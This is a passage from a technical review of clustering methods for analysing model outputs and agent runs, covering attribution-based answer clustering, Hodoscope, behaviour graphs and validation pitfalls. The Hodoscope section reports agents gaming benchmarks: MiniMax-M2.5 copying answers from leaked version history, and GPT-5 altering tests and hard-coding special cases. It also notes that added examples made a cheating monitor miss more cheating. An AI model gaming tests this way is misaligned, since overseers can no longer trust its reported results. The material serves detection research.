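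The tag probably produced two clusters because it appears in a different place in each format, and heatmaps record position. A person still had to recognise that both clusters involved the same shortcut.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that the manual search had missed. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

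*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to a medical classifier and clustered the brain scans as well as the heatmaps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that Lapuschkin and colleagues never explained why they chose spectral clustering, and suggests one reason may be that it can find irregularly shaped clusters.

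### Sampling 500 answers

The horse pictures all received the same label, so the heatmaps alone could separate the strategies. A language model's answers also differ in meaning, so Cho and colleagues look for a single grouping in which each cluster's members are similar in both meaning and attribution.

This work responds to a limitation of circuit analysis, which traces the internal steps behind one chosen answer to one prompt. The model may use different steps to produce a paraphrase of that answer. Clustering many answers first would show which ones are worth tracing.

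For each of 300 ambiguous questions, the researchers sampled answers from Qwen3-8B until they had 500 different ones or had drawn 6,400. They turned off the model's reasoning mode and limited answers to 20 tokens. They sampled each token from the most probable options that together made up 90% of the probability.

Each answer's weight is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This stops long answers from losing weight just because they have more tokens, but the weights then don't reflect how often the model gives each answer. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token answer and a 20-token answer both have a weight of 0.8, although the model is about nine times as likely to produce the shorter one. A cluster with 30% of the weight might therefore contain far more or far less than 30% of the answers users would see.

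### Describing each answer twice

To represent an answer's meaning, the researchers run the question and answer together through a separate model, EmbeddingGemma. They average its activations over the answer's tokens and scale the resulting vector to length 1.

They calculate attribution as in the first section, multiplying strength by slope, and average it over the answer's tokens. They count only features that are active while the model reads the question, up to 4,096 of them, and scale each answer's list to the same overall size. Counting only these features omits the influence of words the model has already written. In a check on the smaller Qwen3-4B, those words became a larger source of attribution than the question only around the 30th token, so the omission matters less for answers of 20 tokens.

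Qwen3-8B processes text from left to right, so the features it activates on the question have the same strengths for all 500 answers, and only the slopes differ. "Computed differently" here means that the same features pushed the model towards different words, not that the model processed the question in different ways.

The attribution also depends on the exact words of the answer, so it can reflect details that have little effect on meaning, such as bold type. Two paraphrases could have different attributions only because their wording differs.

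### The objective

The method minimises

L = H(C) + βₑDₑ + βₐDₐ

H(C) is the entropy of the clusters, −Σ p log p, where p is each cluster's share of the total weight. It is 0 for a single cluster and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 for two clusters of equal weight. Dₑ is the average squared distance between an answer's embedding and the mean of its cluster. Dₐ is the average attribution distance, where an answer's distance is the sum of the absolute differences between its attributions and the medians of its cluster.

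More clusters raise the entropy but bring the answers closer to the centres of their clusters. This trade-off comes from rate–distortion theory, which studies how far data can be compressed for a given loss of detail. The analyst controls the trade-off with two settings, β and γ, where βₑ = γβ and βₐ = (1 − γ)β. A higher β produces more clusters, while a higher γ is meant to shift the emphasis from attribution to meaning.

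The algorithm starts with one cluster and repeats four steps:

1. **Assign.** Move each answer to the cluster with the lowest cost, −log p + βₑ × squared embedding distance + βₐ × attribution distance.
2. **Update.** Recalculate the means and medians.
3. **Split.** Divide a cluster if this lowers L.
4. **Remove.** Delete a cluster and reassign its answers if this lowers L.

The term −log p makes answers more likely to join large clusters. With shares of 80% and 20%, the term is 0.22 for the large cluster and 1.61 for the small one, so an answer joins the small cluster only if its weighted distance to that centre is smaller by more than 1.39. L never increases between steps, but the algorithm can stop at a grouping that is not the best possible.

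### One split, with numbers

A split replaces one cluster with two smaller ones. If they take fractions α and 1 − α of its weight, the split is worthwhile when

βₑΔDₑ + βₐΔDₐ > p × [−α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)]

where ΔDₑ and ΔDₐ are the reductions in distance. The cluster's share p seems to make small clusters easier to split. However, the appendix also multiplies the reductions by p, so it cancels out. An even split must reduce the weighted average distance within the cluster by more than log 2, or 0.69, whatever the cluster's size.

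Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, so that βₑ and βₐ are both 0.25. When the answers to a question form a single cluster, Cho and colleagues report average distances of 0.26 for meaning and 18.85 for attribution. If an even split reduced these to 0.23 and 15.50, it would save

0.25 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 3.35 = 0.0075 + 0.8375 = 0.845

This exceeds 0.69, so the algorithm would accept the split. If the attribution distance fell only to 16.50, the saving would be 0.595 and the algorithm would reject it.

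Meaning contributes almost nothing to either decision. Even a split that eliminated the meaning distance would save only 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.065, less than a tenth of what an even split requires. Across the 20 combinations of β and γ in the main experiment, the highest βₑ is 1.125, which raises the largest possible saving from meaning to only 0.29. Differences in meaning alone therefore could not justify an even split for a typical question at any of these settings.

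In one example from the paper, an accepted split separated answers that mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff from answers framed as true "as of now", which lowered L from 4.61 to 4.57. In another, removing a small cluster that overlapped its neighbour lowered L from 5.54 to 5.42.

### Clusters of style in the song example

For the question of who sang "If god was one of us", the researchers set γ to 0.5 and raised β in steps. At β = 0.5 they got three clusters of answers. Answers in the first gave a formatted song title and a solo artist, those in the second named a band and added some description, and those in the third named a solo artist with minimal formatting. The artists named within each cluster varied widely because the model invented many of them.

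At β = 0.75 there were five clusters. The band cluster had split into answers that listed the members of a supergroup and answers that described the band by genre, such as "a legendary Motown group". At β = 1 there were nine clusters.

These clusters are almost the reverse of what the paper's title describes, since they group answers that differ in content but have a similar style. The attribution makes this likely because it averages over all of an answer's tokens. If the artist's name takes up three of 20 tokens, it supplies only 15% of the average, and the phrasing and formatting supply the rest. An analyst who cared about the name could average over its tokens alone.

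Cho and colleagues also compared the 100 most distinctive features of each cluster. Most clusters at the same β shared fewer than half of these features, while clusters descended from one another shared more. The band cluster's overlaps with its two successors were 0.79 and 0.65. They conclude that successive splits activate "genuinely distinct neural pathways".

The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Before choosing the distinctive features, the researchers subtracted the average attribution of all the clusters, which removes much of what the clusters have in common. The algorithm had also formed the clusters largely by separating answers with different attributions, so some difference between them was inevitable.

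### What the 94% measures

The main experiment compares the joint method with k-means on meaning alone and on attribution alone. For each setting, the researchers chose the number of k-means clusters whose entropy best matched that of the joint clusters. They calculated the mixed distortion, γDₑ + (1 − γ)Dₐ, where lower is better. The joint method had the lowest value in 94% of settings.

The results for β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 are typical:

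| Method | Entropy | Meaning distance | Attribution distance | Mixed distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint clustering | 0.75 | 0.23 | 13.56 | 6.89 |
| K-means on meaning | 0.88 | 0.18 | 49.15 | 24.66 |
| K-means on attribution | 0.88 | 0.21 | 40.62 | 20.41 |

The joint method wins all 20 settings in the main results, so the 94% must count something else, perhaps a wider range of settings. A win is expected in either case, because mixed distortion is part of what the joint method minimises, while k-means minimises squared distances in one source. The result shows that the algorithm works as designed, but not that its clusters are more useful or more real.

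Attribution accounts for about 98% of the joint method's mixed distortion in the table (0.5 × 13.56 out of 6.89), even though γ = 0.5 gives both sources equal weight. The same problem arises when sources share one table. The two contributions would be equal before any split only if γ were about 0.986, but the highest value tested was 0.9.

The other results confirm how little the weight on meaning affects the joint clusters' averages. With both weights at 0.375, the average entropy was 1.40, the meaning distance 0.20 and the attribution distance 10.73. Raising the weight on meaning, βₑ, to 0.875 while keeping βₐ at 0.375 gave averages of 1.47, 0.20 and 10.44, respectively.

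At γ = 0.9, where meaning has nine times the weight of attribution, the method finds hardly any clusters. The entropy is at most 0.16, compared with 0.69 for two equal clusters. So in these experiments, raising γ mostly reduces the number of clusters instead of producing clusters based on meaning.

Across all 20 settings, the joint clusters never had a smaller meaning distance than k-means on attribution. Their advantage in mixed distortion therefore comes entirely from attribution, where a method that uses only attribution should be hard to beat.

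### An impossible gap

K-means run on attribution performs much worse on attribution than the joint method does. Part of the gap could be because k-means uses means as cluster centres, while the joint method uses medians, which minimise the sum of absolute differences.

But this can't explain the whole gap. At γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the joint method leaves all the answers in one cluster, with an attribution distance of 18.85. K-means on attribution has a distance of 45.08 and an entropy of 0.60, which means it has at least two clusters. Dividing a cluster can't increase the average distance to the medians, and replacing medians with means can at most double it. The k-means distance should therefore be at most 2 × 18.85 = 37.70.

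The two figures can't both be right if they use the same answers, weights and scaling. Different scaling could explain the discrepancy, but Cho and colleagues do not comment on it. Until someone explains it, the size of the joint method's lead is not reliable evidence.

Results on Gemma3-4B, which is from another model family, add to the doubt. K-means on attribution had a lower mixed distortion than the joint method in four of nine settings, though the differences were small. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, for example, k-means scored 4.42 and the joint method 4.70. On Qwen3-8B, the joint method's score at the same setting was about a third of the k-means score. The joint method also scored better than k-means in every reported setting on 209 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but those tests used Qwen models.

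The paper's introduction mentions comparisons with multi-view fusion methods, but none of its tables includes one. The results therefore don't show whether the joint method improves on simply joining the two lists with suitable weights.

Cho and colleagues also don't establish that any cluster is jointly visible, meaning that it appears when the sources are combined but not in either source alone. They do show that k-means clusters that are clear in one source can be poor in the other, so the two sources divide the answers differently. They could test for joint visibility by running their algorithm with γ = 0 and γ = 1, adjusting β to keep the number of clusters similar, and checking which joint clusters have no match in either run.

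### Steering towards a cluster

Steering means changing a model's internal features while it runs to see whether its output changes as predicted. This tests the clusters without relying on distances.

For each cluster, Cho and colleagues chose a representative answer near its centre and found the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions for it. They strengthened the features that supported the answer and weakened those that opposed it, or did the reverse. The strength of the change, ε, ranged from −1 to 1. Setting ε to 1 doubled the supporting features and reduced the opposing ones to zero.

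The researchers measured the change in the model's score for up to 10 answers from the cluster, using the same score as the attribution. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between ε and this change. This correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if the score rises with every increase in ε and about 0 if there is no consistent trend.

Across nine settings on the ambiguous questions, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 with the representative answer from a joint cluster. With a randomly chosen answer from the same cluster, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, and the representative answer did better in every setting. With a representative answer from a meaning-only k-means cluster, they ranged from −0.13 to 0.05.

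The answers in one cluster said that a television programme's production company or budget had funded it. Strengthening the representative answer's features raised the scores of other answers in the cluster by 0.598 on average, compared with only 0.068 for a random member's features. That member described the programme as a spinoff, so it may have been in the wrong cluster.

### What steering can confirm

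A positive correlation is partly built into the experiment. Suppose three features have attributions of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 for the representative answer. At ε = 0.1, the first and third grow by 10% and the second shrinks by 10%. The attributions predict that the answer's score will rise by 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.1. Each feature's change has the same sign as its attribution, so the prediction is always positive when ε is positive.

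For the representative answer, steering mainly tests whether the attribution estimate is accurate. For the other answers, it also tests whether they depend on the same features. The joint method is likely to do well on the second test because it selects answers with similar attributions. The near-zero result for meaning-only clusters suggests that answers with similar meanings often don't share the features that matter most.

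The experiment has no comparison with clusters based on attribution alone. These might steer just as well, so the results don't show that adding meaning helps.

The reported measure also covers only the target cluster. Many answers to a question share phrases such as "The song was performed by", and strengthening the features behind those phrases could raise the scores of every cluster. Comparing the target with the other clusters would show whether the effect is specific to the target. Letting the steered model write new answers would show whether it gives the target kind of answer more often.

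Cho and colleagues claimed "cluster-level causality" in one version of their abstract and "interventional evidence" in the final one. In their slides, they wrote that "clusters are causally steerable". The more modest "interventional evidence" fits the results better, because the steering shows that changing certain features can affect the scores of answers in a cluster, but the cluster itself may not be a distinct mechanism.

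### Steering on other models and tasks

The appendix repeats the steering experiment on Qwen3-4B and on MMLU. The ranges below are Spearman correlations across settings. The second row covers runs that changed both supporting and opposing features, and the first also includes runs that changed only one kind.

| Model and questions | Representative answer | Random answer from the same cluster | Meaning-only clusters |
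|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ambiguous questions | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, ambiguous questions | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.83 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

On Qwen3-4B, steering works much better, but a random answer works about as well as the representative one. Cho and colleagues explain that answers in the same cluster share about 95% of their top 10 features on this model. The representative answer's advantage on Qwen3-8B may therefore depend on how mixed the clusters are.

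Steering Qwen3-8B on MMLU fails with all three methods. Weakening the supporting features and strengthening the opposing ones should lower the scores of the target answers. At full strength, these changes instead raised the scores by 4.0 to 5.1 on average. The slopes used to compute the attributions may not hold for changes this large.

The two models also respond to different features on the ambiguous questions. In Qwen3-8B, changing five supporting features gave correlations of 0.24 to 0.42, while changing five opposing features gave 0.06 to 0.19. In Qwen3-4B, the opposing features gave the higher correlations, at 0.79 to 0.89, compared with 0.22 to 0.49 for the supporting features. Results from one model therefore don't reliably predict results from the other, even within the same family.

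The researchers also applied the method to the written reasoning of a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two sets of maths problems. For each pair of steps, they clustered 64 possible versions of the later step and steered with features from the earlier one. The average correlation was only 0.13. Features from the first step had a clear effect on the second, with a correlation of 0.64, and the correlation was still 0.27 for the twelfth. For every pair that did not include the first step, the correlation was between −0.17 and 0.16.

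Applying the method to long agent runs would take a lot of compute, because each sampled answer needs its own attribution calculation. Cho and colleagues suggest that less compute-intensive summaries of the computation might solve this. They also note that they have no systematic way to label the clusters, since a single cluster can mix an answer's content with its formatting and how cautiously it is phrased.

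## Agent runs: metadata as input, as contrast and as check

Researchers who cluster long agent runs mostly use logs rather than attributions. A log records what the agent did and how its environment responded, along with metadata such as the task and the outcome.

An analyst can use metadata in three ways. The first is to include them as columns in the data to be clustered, as FailureScope did with pass/fail results. The second is to use them as labels for comparing groups of runs, for example to see which model shows a behaviour most often. The third is to leave them out of the clustering and use them afterwards as evidence about whether the clusters mean anything.

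### Why one column cannot be both input and check

Suppose a table describes 200 agent runs, 100 successes and 100 failures, and every column except the outcome is noise. If the outcome is included in the clustering with enough weight, k-means with two clusters will separate the successes from the failures. Reporting this split as a discovery would be a mistake, because the algorithm used the outcome to form the clusters. If the analyst instead leaves the outcome out of the clustering, about half the runs in each cluster will be successes, which correctly suggests that the clusters are unrelated to success.

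Holding back a column to check the clusters doesn't help much if a closely correlated column is used to form them. For example, running time is a weak check on clusters formed from the number of steps, because runs with more steps usually take longer.

Comparing groups can raise the same problem. Suppose two models behave identically and contribute equally to a map of actions, which an analyst divides into 100 regions of ten actions each. By chance, about one region will contain nine or more actions from the first model. An analyst who searches for the most lopsided region will find it, so its imbalance isn't evidence of a real difference. To check for one, the analyst has to count the actions in that region again, using runs that weren't used in the search.

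*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that uses metadata mainly as labels. In its simplest mode, the system runs k-means on embeddings of agents' steps and stores the metadata alongside the clusters in a database. An engineer can then look up how often a cluster occurs under each model or in each month. The system assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster, so the clusters keep their definitions as the data grow. But it also has to assign new kinds of behaviour to old clusters, where they look like increases in familiar behaviour. Dar acknowledges that an old set of clusters can give an outdated view of new data.

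### When clusters recover the task or the software

Clusters can also simply reproduce groupings already in the metadata. Biologists call it a batch effect when samples from different laboratories or days differ for technical reasons. With agents, the batch may be the task, the model version or the framework (the software that gives a model its tools and workflow).

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 64,380 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. Three of the language models appeared in six to eight frameworks each. With the model held fixed, the framework accounted for 17% to 90% of the variation in how runs ranked on measures of their actions. Clustering all these runs together could easily group them by framework.

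Log processing can create batches too. In the function-calling data of *Divergent Paths*, each tool call counts as a separate step for two of the models, but all the calls in one turn count as a single step for the third, GPT-5-mini. This difference was an accident of the order in which the data was processed. Clustering the steps of all three models together might separate GPT-5-mini for this reason alone.

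One remedy is to cluster runs of the same task by the same model, as *Divergent Paths* does. Another is to remove project and file names from the text before embedding it. Neither helps if a batch and the behaviour of interest always occur together. The runs that Ma and colleagues collected cover only 74 of 792 possible pairings of a framework with a model family, and most frameworks appear with just one family. For those frameworks, the runs can't show whether an odd behaviour comes from the framework or the model.

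### Subtracting one group's map from another's

Sometimes the difference between batches is what the analyst wants to find. Ziqian Zhong, Shashwat Saxena and Aditi Raghunathan built the tool in *Hodoscope* on the idea that misbehaviour is often distinctive. A model that cheats on a test does things that other models on the same test don't, or that it doesn't do itself on other tests. The tool works in five steps:

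1. Split each run into actions, which are individual tool calls. A language model summarises what each action did and why, in about ten words each, without naming files or projects. Two agents that search different projects for a function should get nearly the same summary.
2. Turn each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
3. Place the embeddings on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Smaller groups get extra copies of their actions at this stage, so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.
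4. Estimate each group's density across the map, without the extra copies, by putting a small bell-shaped mound on every action and averaging the mounds.
5. Subtract the average density of the other groups.

For K groups, the result for group g at point p is

Δ(g, p) = density of g at p − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

Suppose one region of the map holds 90 of one model's 500 actions and 10 of another's 500. The shares are 18% and 2%, a difference of 16 percentage points. Comparing shares instead of counts keeps a model from scoring higher only because it has more actions. If the second model had 5,000 actions, with 100 in the region, its share would still be 2%. If there were a third model with a share of 8%, the first model would be compared with the average of the other two, which is 5%, and the difference would shrink to 13 points. If every model had a share of 18%,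 the difference would be zero, even if the behaviour were cheating.

The map shows density, the share per unit of area, so a rare behaviour can still stand out if its actions lie close together. For example, a behaviour with an 18% share spread over two units of area has a density of 0.09, while one with a 2% share within a tenth of a unit has a density of 0.2.

The tool colours the regions where a group is overrepresented, and a person clicks on points there to read the original actions. It doesn't draw cluster boundaries or classify behaviours as bad. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35.

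### A flaw in a benchmark

The researchers used the tool to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and asks agents to write it again. One region of the map belonged almost entirely to MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark had left the projects' version history in place, and the model was finding the original code there and copying it. After the researchers reported the flaw, the maintainers fixed it and tested the models again:

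| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

The model's name served as the contrast. The scores and running times were not used to draw the map, so they could serve as checks. MiniMax-M2.5's running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the fix, as one would expect if the model had been taking a shortcut.

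All ten scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other models lost two. Ordinary variation between runs could explain part of a two-task loss, so the case is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5.

Zhong and colleagues also recovered two known problems. They found a similar leak of version history in tests of the model iQuest-Coder-V1. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, they found that GPT-5 cheated using several separate strategies, including changing the tests and adding special cases to the code.

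### How much reading the tool saves

The tool can also suggest an order in which to read a group's actions. It multiplies a weight based on the density difference by the distance to the nearest action already on the list, which favours distinctive actions but keeps moving around the map. The researchers measured how many actions someone would read in this order before reaching the first clear case of cheating. The averages below come from ten repetitions, each with a random half of the data:

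| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without subtracting the other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Random reading takes 6 to 23 times as many actions as the full method. The method did about as well with an older, weaker pair of models for the summaries and embeddings, reaching the first case after two to four actions.

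The HDBSCAN version formed clusters from the other groups' actions and then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. It did worse even though the researchers used the known answers to choose its minimum cluster size, probably because it can't distinguish a lone oddity from a behaviour the target group repeats many times.

Subtracting the other groups, which is the tool's central idea, clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench. Even there, the results without it varied widely, with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 72. On the other two tests, starting with the target group's densest regions worked almost as well. ImpossibleBench is also the least independent of the three tests, because Zhong and Raghunathan helped create it and the team had used ordinary actions from it to tune the summaries.

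These savings come from a simulation in which a fixed rule recognised the cheating, which a human reader might miss. Claude Opus 4.6 called one agent's search through version history routine until the researchers described the exploit. The measurement also assumes that the reader has already picked the right model, and Commit0 had 15 to choose from. The researchers' own reviews took less than ten minutes per case, but there is no comparison with outside reviewers.

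The advantage is smaller for someone who reads more than the first example. Among the first 20 actions on Commit0, the full method found an average of 5.6 cases and random reading found 3.3. On iQuest, the averages were 1.3 and 0.7. The smaller advantage is partly by design, because the method moves on to other regions once it has sampled one.

Discoveries of this kind can help automated monitors, but they can also make them worse. The researchers added six examples from the ImpossibleBench map to the instructions of language models that judge whether a run contains cheating. The AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1, but fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. With 5% of honest runs falsely flagged, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86%. The examples may have caused it to miss other ways to cheat.

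### What a flat map can hide

Because the tool estimates density after the projection, it can't recover a distinction that the projection loses. Suppose 18% of one model's actions are harmless searches and 18% of another's are attempts to copy the answer. If t-SNE puts both kinds in the same place, the two densities cancel and the map shows no difference. The next section covers how such projections distort distances and cluster sizes.

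The researchers chose t-SNE over four alternatives because its clusters were the easiest to interpret. They warn that a behaviour that appears in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The map also treats each action separately. An agent that reads a password file and then sends a message may be doing something very different from one that sends the message first, but both add the same two points to the map.

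### The same error rate can mean different things

Even a well-measured behaviour may be a good sign for one agent and a bad sign for another. Ma and colleagues examined this for 126 configurations, each a pairing of a framework with a language model. For the 119 configurations with enough successes and failures, they compared every successful run with every failed one and calculated

r = share of pairs in which the successful run has the lower error rate − share in which it has the higher

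If the successful run has the lower error rate in 60% of pairs and the higher in 40%, r is 0.2. Successful runs tended to have fewer errors in 47 configurations and more errors in 48. The average effect was 0.006, so an analyst who pooled all the configurations would conclude that errors are unrelated to success.

A cluster of runs with many errors isn't necessarily a cluster of failed runs. Suppose it contains 100 runs from each of two frameworks, and 70 runs succeed in the first framework but only 30 in the second. The cluster's success rate is 50%, which isn't the rate for either framework. An analyst should therefore check outcomes within each framework before naming a cluster "failures".

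The effects varied more between configurations than noise can explain, with about 69% of the variation left over, so some configurations do seem to differ. This is better evidence that errors play opposite roles than the even split, which Ma and colleagues treat as direct evidence. If every true effect were zero, random noise would still produce a roughly even split. Probably fewer configurations have truly opposite effects than the counts suggest. Some of the variation could also come from differences in difficulty, because each configuration solves a different set of problems.

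The researchers suggest that errors indicate persistent repair in frameworks that repeatedly edit and test, but indicate that the agent is lost in frameworks built for long exploration. This is plausible but untested. The framework explained 35.5% of the variation in the effect of error rate, while randomly shuffled framework labels explained 33% on average across the measures and sometimes more than 45%. The framework explained 64% of the variation in the effect of the number of turns, well above chance. But shorter runs did better in 111 configurations and worse in only 4, so this effect varied mostly in strength.

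The best evidence that a reversal is linked to the framework comes from the variety of actions near the end of a run. Low variety was associated with success in 45 configurations and with failure in 46, and the framework explained more of this difference than shuffled labels usually did.

The study also clustered the 126 configurations, running k-means on 16 behavioural measures after reducing them to three dimensions. The silhouette score was higher for four clusters (0.40) than for five (0.32), but the researchers chose five because they considered the extra distinction useful. The clusters did not simply match the frameworks. The mini-swe-agent framework, for example, appeared in more than one cluster because its runs were short with weak models and long with strong ones.

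Success rates were not among the 16 measures, so they are a fair check on the clusters. The clusters' average success rates ranged from 42.1% to 57.6%, but individual configurations within the largest cluster ranged from almost 0% to 77%. A configuration's cluster is therefore a poor guide to how well it performs.

### Linking clusters in time

Two runs can contain the same actions in a different order. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) keeps the order by clustering short stretches of each run and recording which cluster follows which. Its cases come from robots controlled by neural networks.

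They cluster activations, which they collect by saving the output of the network's observation encoder at every moment. They average these over overlapping time windows to reduce noise, compress the averages with UMAP, and cluster the windows from all the runs with k-means. Consecutive windows in the same cluster become one segment, which turns a run into a short sequence of behaviours. A vision-language model names each behaviour from sample pictures.

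The graph then has a node for each behaviour and an arrow for each transition. The number on an arrow is

w(u → v) = transitions from u to v / all transitions out of u

If robots leave the behaviour "grasp the bowl" 50 times, and 30 of these lead to "lift", 10 to "grasp again" and 10 to the end of a failed run, the arrows to these are labelled 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Success and failure are added only as end points, after the clustering, so they can be used to compare behaviours. The graph colours each behaviour by the share of runs passing through it that succeed. A low share doesn't mean that the behaviour causes failure, since robots may "grasp again", for example, only when something has already gone wrong.

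Multiplying the numbers along a path gives its probability only if the next behaviour depends on the current one alone. Suppose 50 runs go from A to C and succeed, while 50 go from B to C and fail. In the graph, C leads to success half the time, so the path from A through C to success gets a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.25, when the true figure is 0.5. Bauer and colleagues offer a tree as an alternative, with separate nodes for C after A and C after B. The tree gives the right probability here but grows with every new ordering of behaviours.

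In a study with three robot tasks, 18 participants looked at 60 runs per task and chose which extra training examples to collect. The researchers assigned them either the graph or videos for the first two tasks and let them choose for the third, where 16 chose the graph. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the graph 26 points lower than videos for time pressure and 23 points lower for effort. These ratings reflect participants' impressions and don't measure how long the tasks took.

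The choices were similar in quality. The researchers had retrained the robot on each option in advance, so they could calculate the loss in success rate from each choice. The graph's average loss was 0.9 percentage points larger, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points smaller to 8.5 points larger, so the graph could still be moderately worse. In one of the tasks, no option made a significant difference, so that task could hardly reveal a bad choice.

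### A check that contains its own answer

Bauer and colleagues also used the graphs to estimate how far a robot had progressed through its task. Over 43 datasets, the estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the true order in time, compared with 0.769 for a neural network trained on the same activations.

This result is weaker evidence about the clusters than it seems, because time is both an input to the method and the check on it. The method gives each behaviour a share of the task and raises the estimate steadily as time passes within a segment. The target is a straight line from 0 to 1 over the run. A graph with only one behaviour would therefore get a perfect score, because its estimate would be the fraction of the run that had passed.

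Predicting success from the final estimate is a fairer test, because a graph with one behaviour would do no better than chance. The graphs had an average AUC of 0.802, about the same as the neural network (0.804) and slightly below Robometer, a general-purpose progress estimator (0.824).

The researchers also compared the segments with boundaries marked by the robot's gripper opening and closing. A segment counted as correct if its overlap with a true segment, divided by the total span of the two, was at least 0.75. The average F1 was 0.226 with the controller's activations, 0.132 with the robot's own position data and 0.113 with features from a general image model. Even the activations matched poorly, perhaps partly because gripper movements are only a rough guide to where behaviours begin. With activations, F1 was 0.160 using UMAP and 0.264 without compression. Bauer and colleagues still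 prefer UMAP because they find its graphs easier to read.

### Does order help to predict success?

*Divergent Paths* allows a more direct test of how much the order of steps matters. It clusters steps with HDBSCAN, so that each run of a task becomes a sequence of cluster numbers. A simple classifier trained on about 33 runs then predicts whether the others succeed. The paper does this for three models on three benchmarks, covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis.

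A classifier given only which clusters a run visited, and how often, had AUCs from 0.688 to 0.919. Adding pairs of consecutive clusters raised the AUC in three of the nine combinations, and only one gain was substantial, from 0.913 to 0.948 for GPT-5-mini on function calling. In seven of the nine, adding sequences of up to five clusters gave a lower AUC than ignoring order. With 33 runs to learn from, most long sequences are probably too rare to be useful.

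The clustering didn't use the outcome, so these AUCs are evidence that the clusters are related to success. But the clusters weren't essential for predicting it, since a classifier that used each run's average embedding did better in five of the nine combinations and worse in four.

The study also compares data sources for language-model agents, which is rarely done. The researchers clustered the actions alone, the environment's responses alone, both in one table, and both separately with the two sequences merged afterwards. The joint table gave the best predictions in four combinations, the separate clusterings in three and the responses alone in two. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on customer service, the responses alone reached 0.955 and the joint table 0.866. Combining sources helped in most cases, but an analyst couldn't have known in advance where it would make predictions worse.

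Adding the agent's written reasoning as a third source made the clusters worse at predicting success. For Qwen3-Next-80B on customer service, their AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.852. The AUC from average embeddings barely changed, from 0.910 to 0.906, so the reasoning added little information about success and interfered with the clustering. This result covers one benchmark and one model, because the other two models don't reveal their reasoning.

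### Grouping explanations of failures

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, group failures using a language model's judgement instead of a distance measure. Starting at the moment of failure in a video of a robot run, they work outwards and keep each frame that differs noticeably from the last one kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro then explains the failure from these frames, the task and the robot's plan. OpenAI's o4-mini sorts the explanations into named groups several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results. It then assigns each run to a group or marks it as an outlier.

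The method uses metadata as input, since the plan and the time of the failure influence each explanation. It preserves the order of events only if the explanation mentions it.

The researchers tested the method on RoboFail, which has 100 simulated and 30 real runs of kitchen tasks with expert explanations. A language model judged that the method's explanations agreed with the experts' for 76% of simulated runs and 57% of real ones. Sampling frames at fixed intervals gave at most 69% and 43%. Even with the better method, many of the explanations that go into the clustering may be wrong, and clustering can't correct them.

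Gupta and colleagues also gave the same explanations to BERTopic, a program that clusters text embeddings and lists each cluster's typical words. One cluster's words included "water", "mug" and "sink", another's "egg", "pan" and "potato", and a third's "bread" and "toaster". These clusters largely reflect the kitchen task, which is a batch effect. The language model's groups were closer to causes, such as failures of perception, planning or control.

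All the runs in this dataset failed, so a group such as "failed grasps" shows how often a problem occurs among failures, but not whether it also occurs in successful runs. A robot might fumble its first grasp just as often when it goes on to succeed.

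## Testing whether the clusters are there

BERTopic's clusters of robot failures matched something real, the kitchen task, but a clustering algorithm can also return groups that match nothing real. K-means divides any data into as many clusters as the analyst asks for, and HDBSCAN can label a chance clump of points as a cluster. Without ground truth, the analyst has to compare the clusters with what the same method would produce on data without clusters. The hard part is deciding what such data would look like.

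### Scores that favour round clusters

An internal score rates a grouping using only the data that produced it. The silhouette is one example. Another is the Davies–Bouldin index, which calculates for every two clusters

R = (average distance to the centre in one cluster + the same in the other) / distance between the two centres

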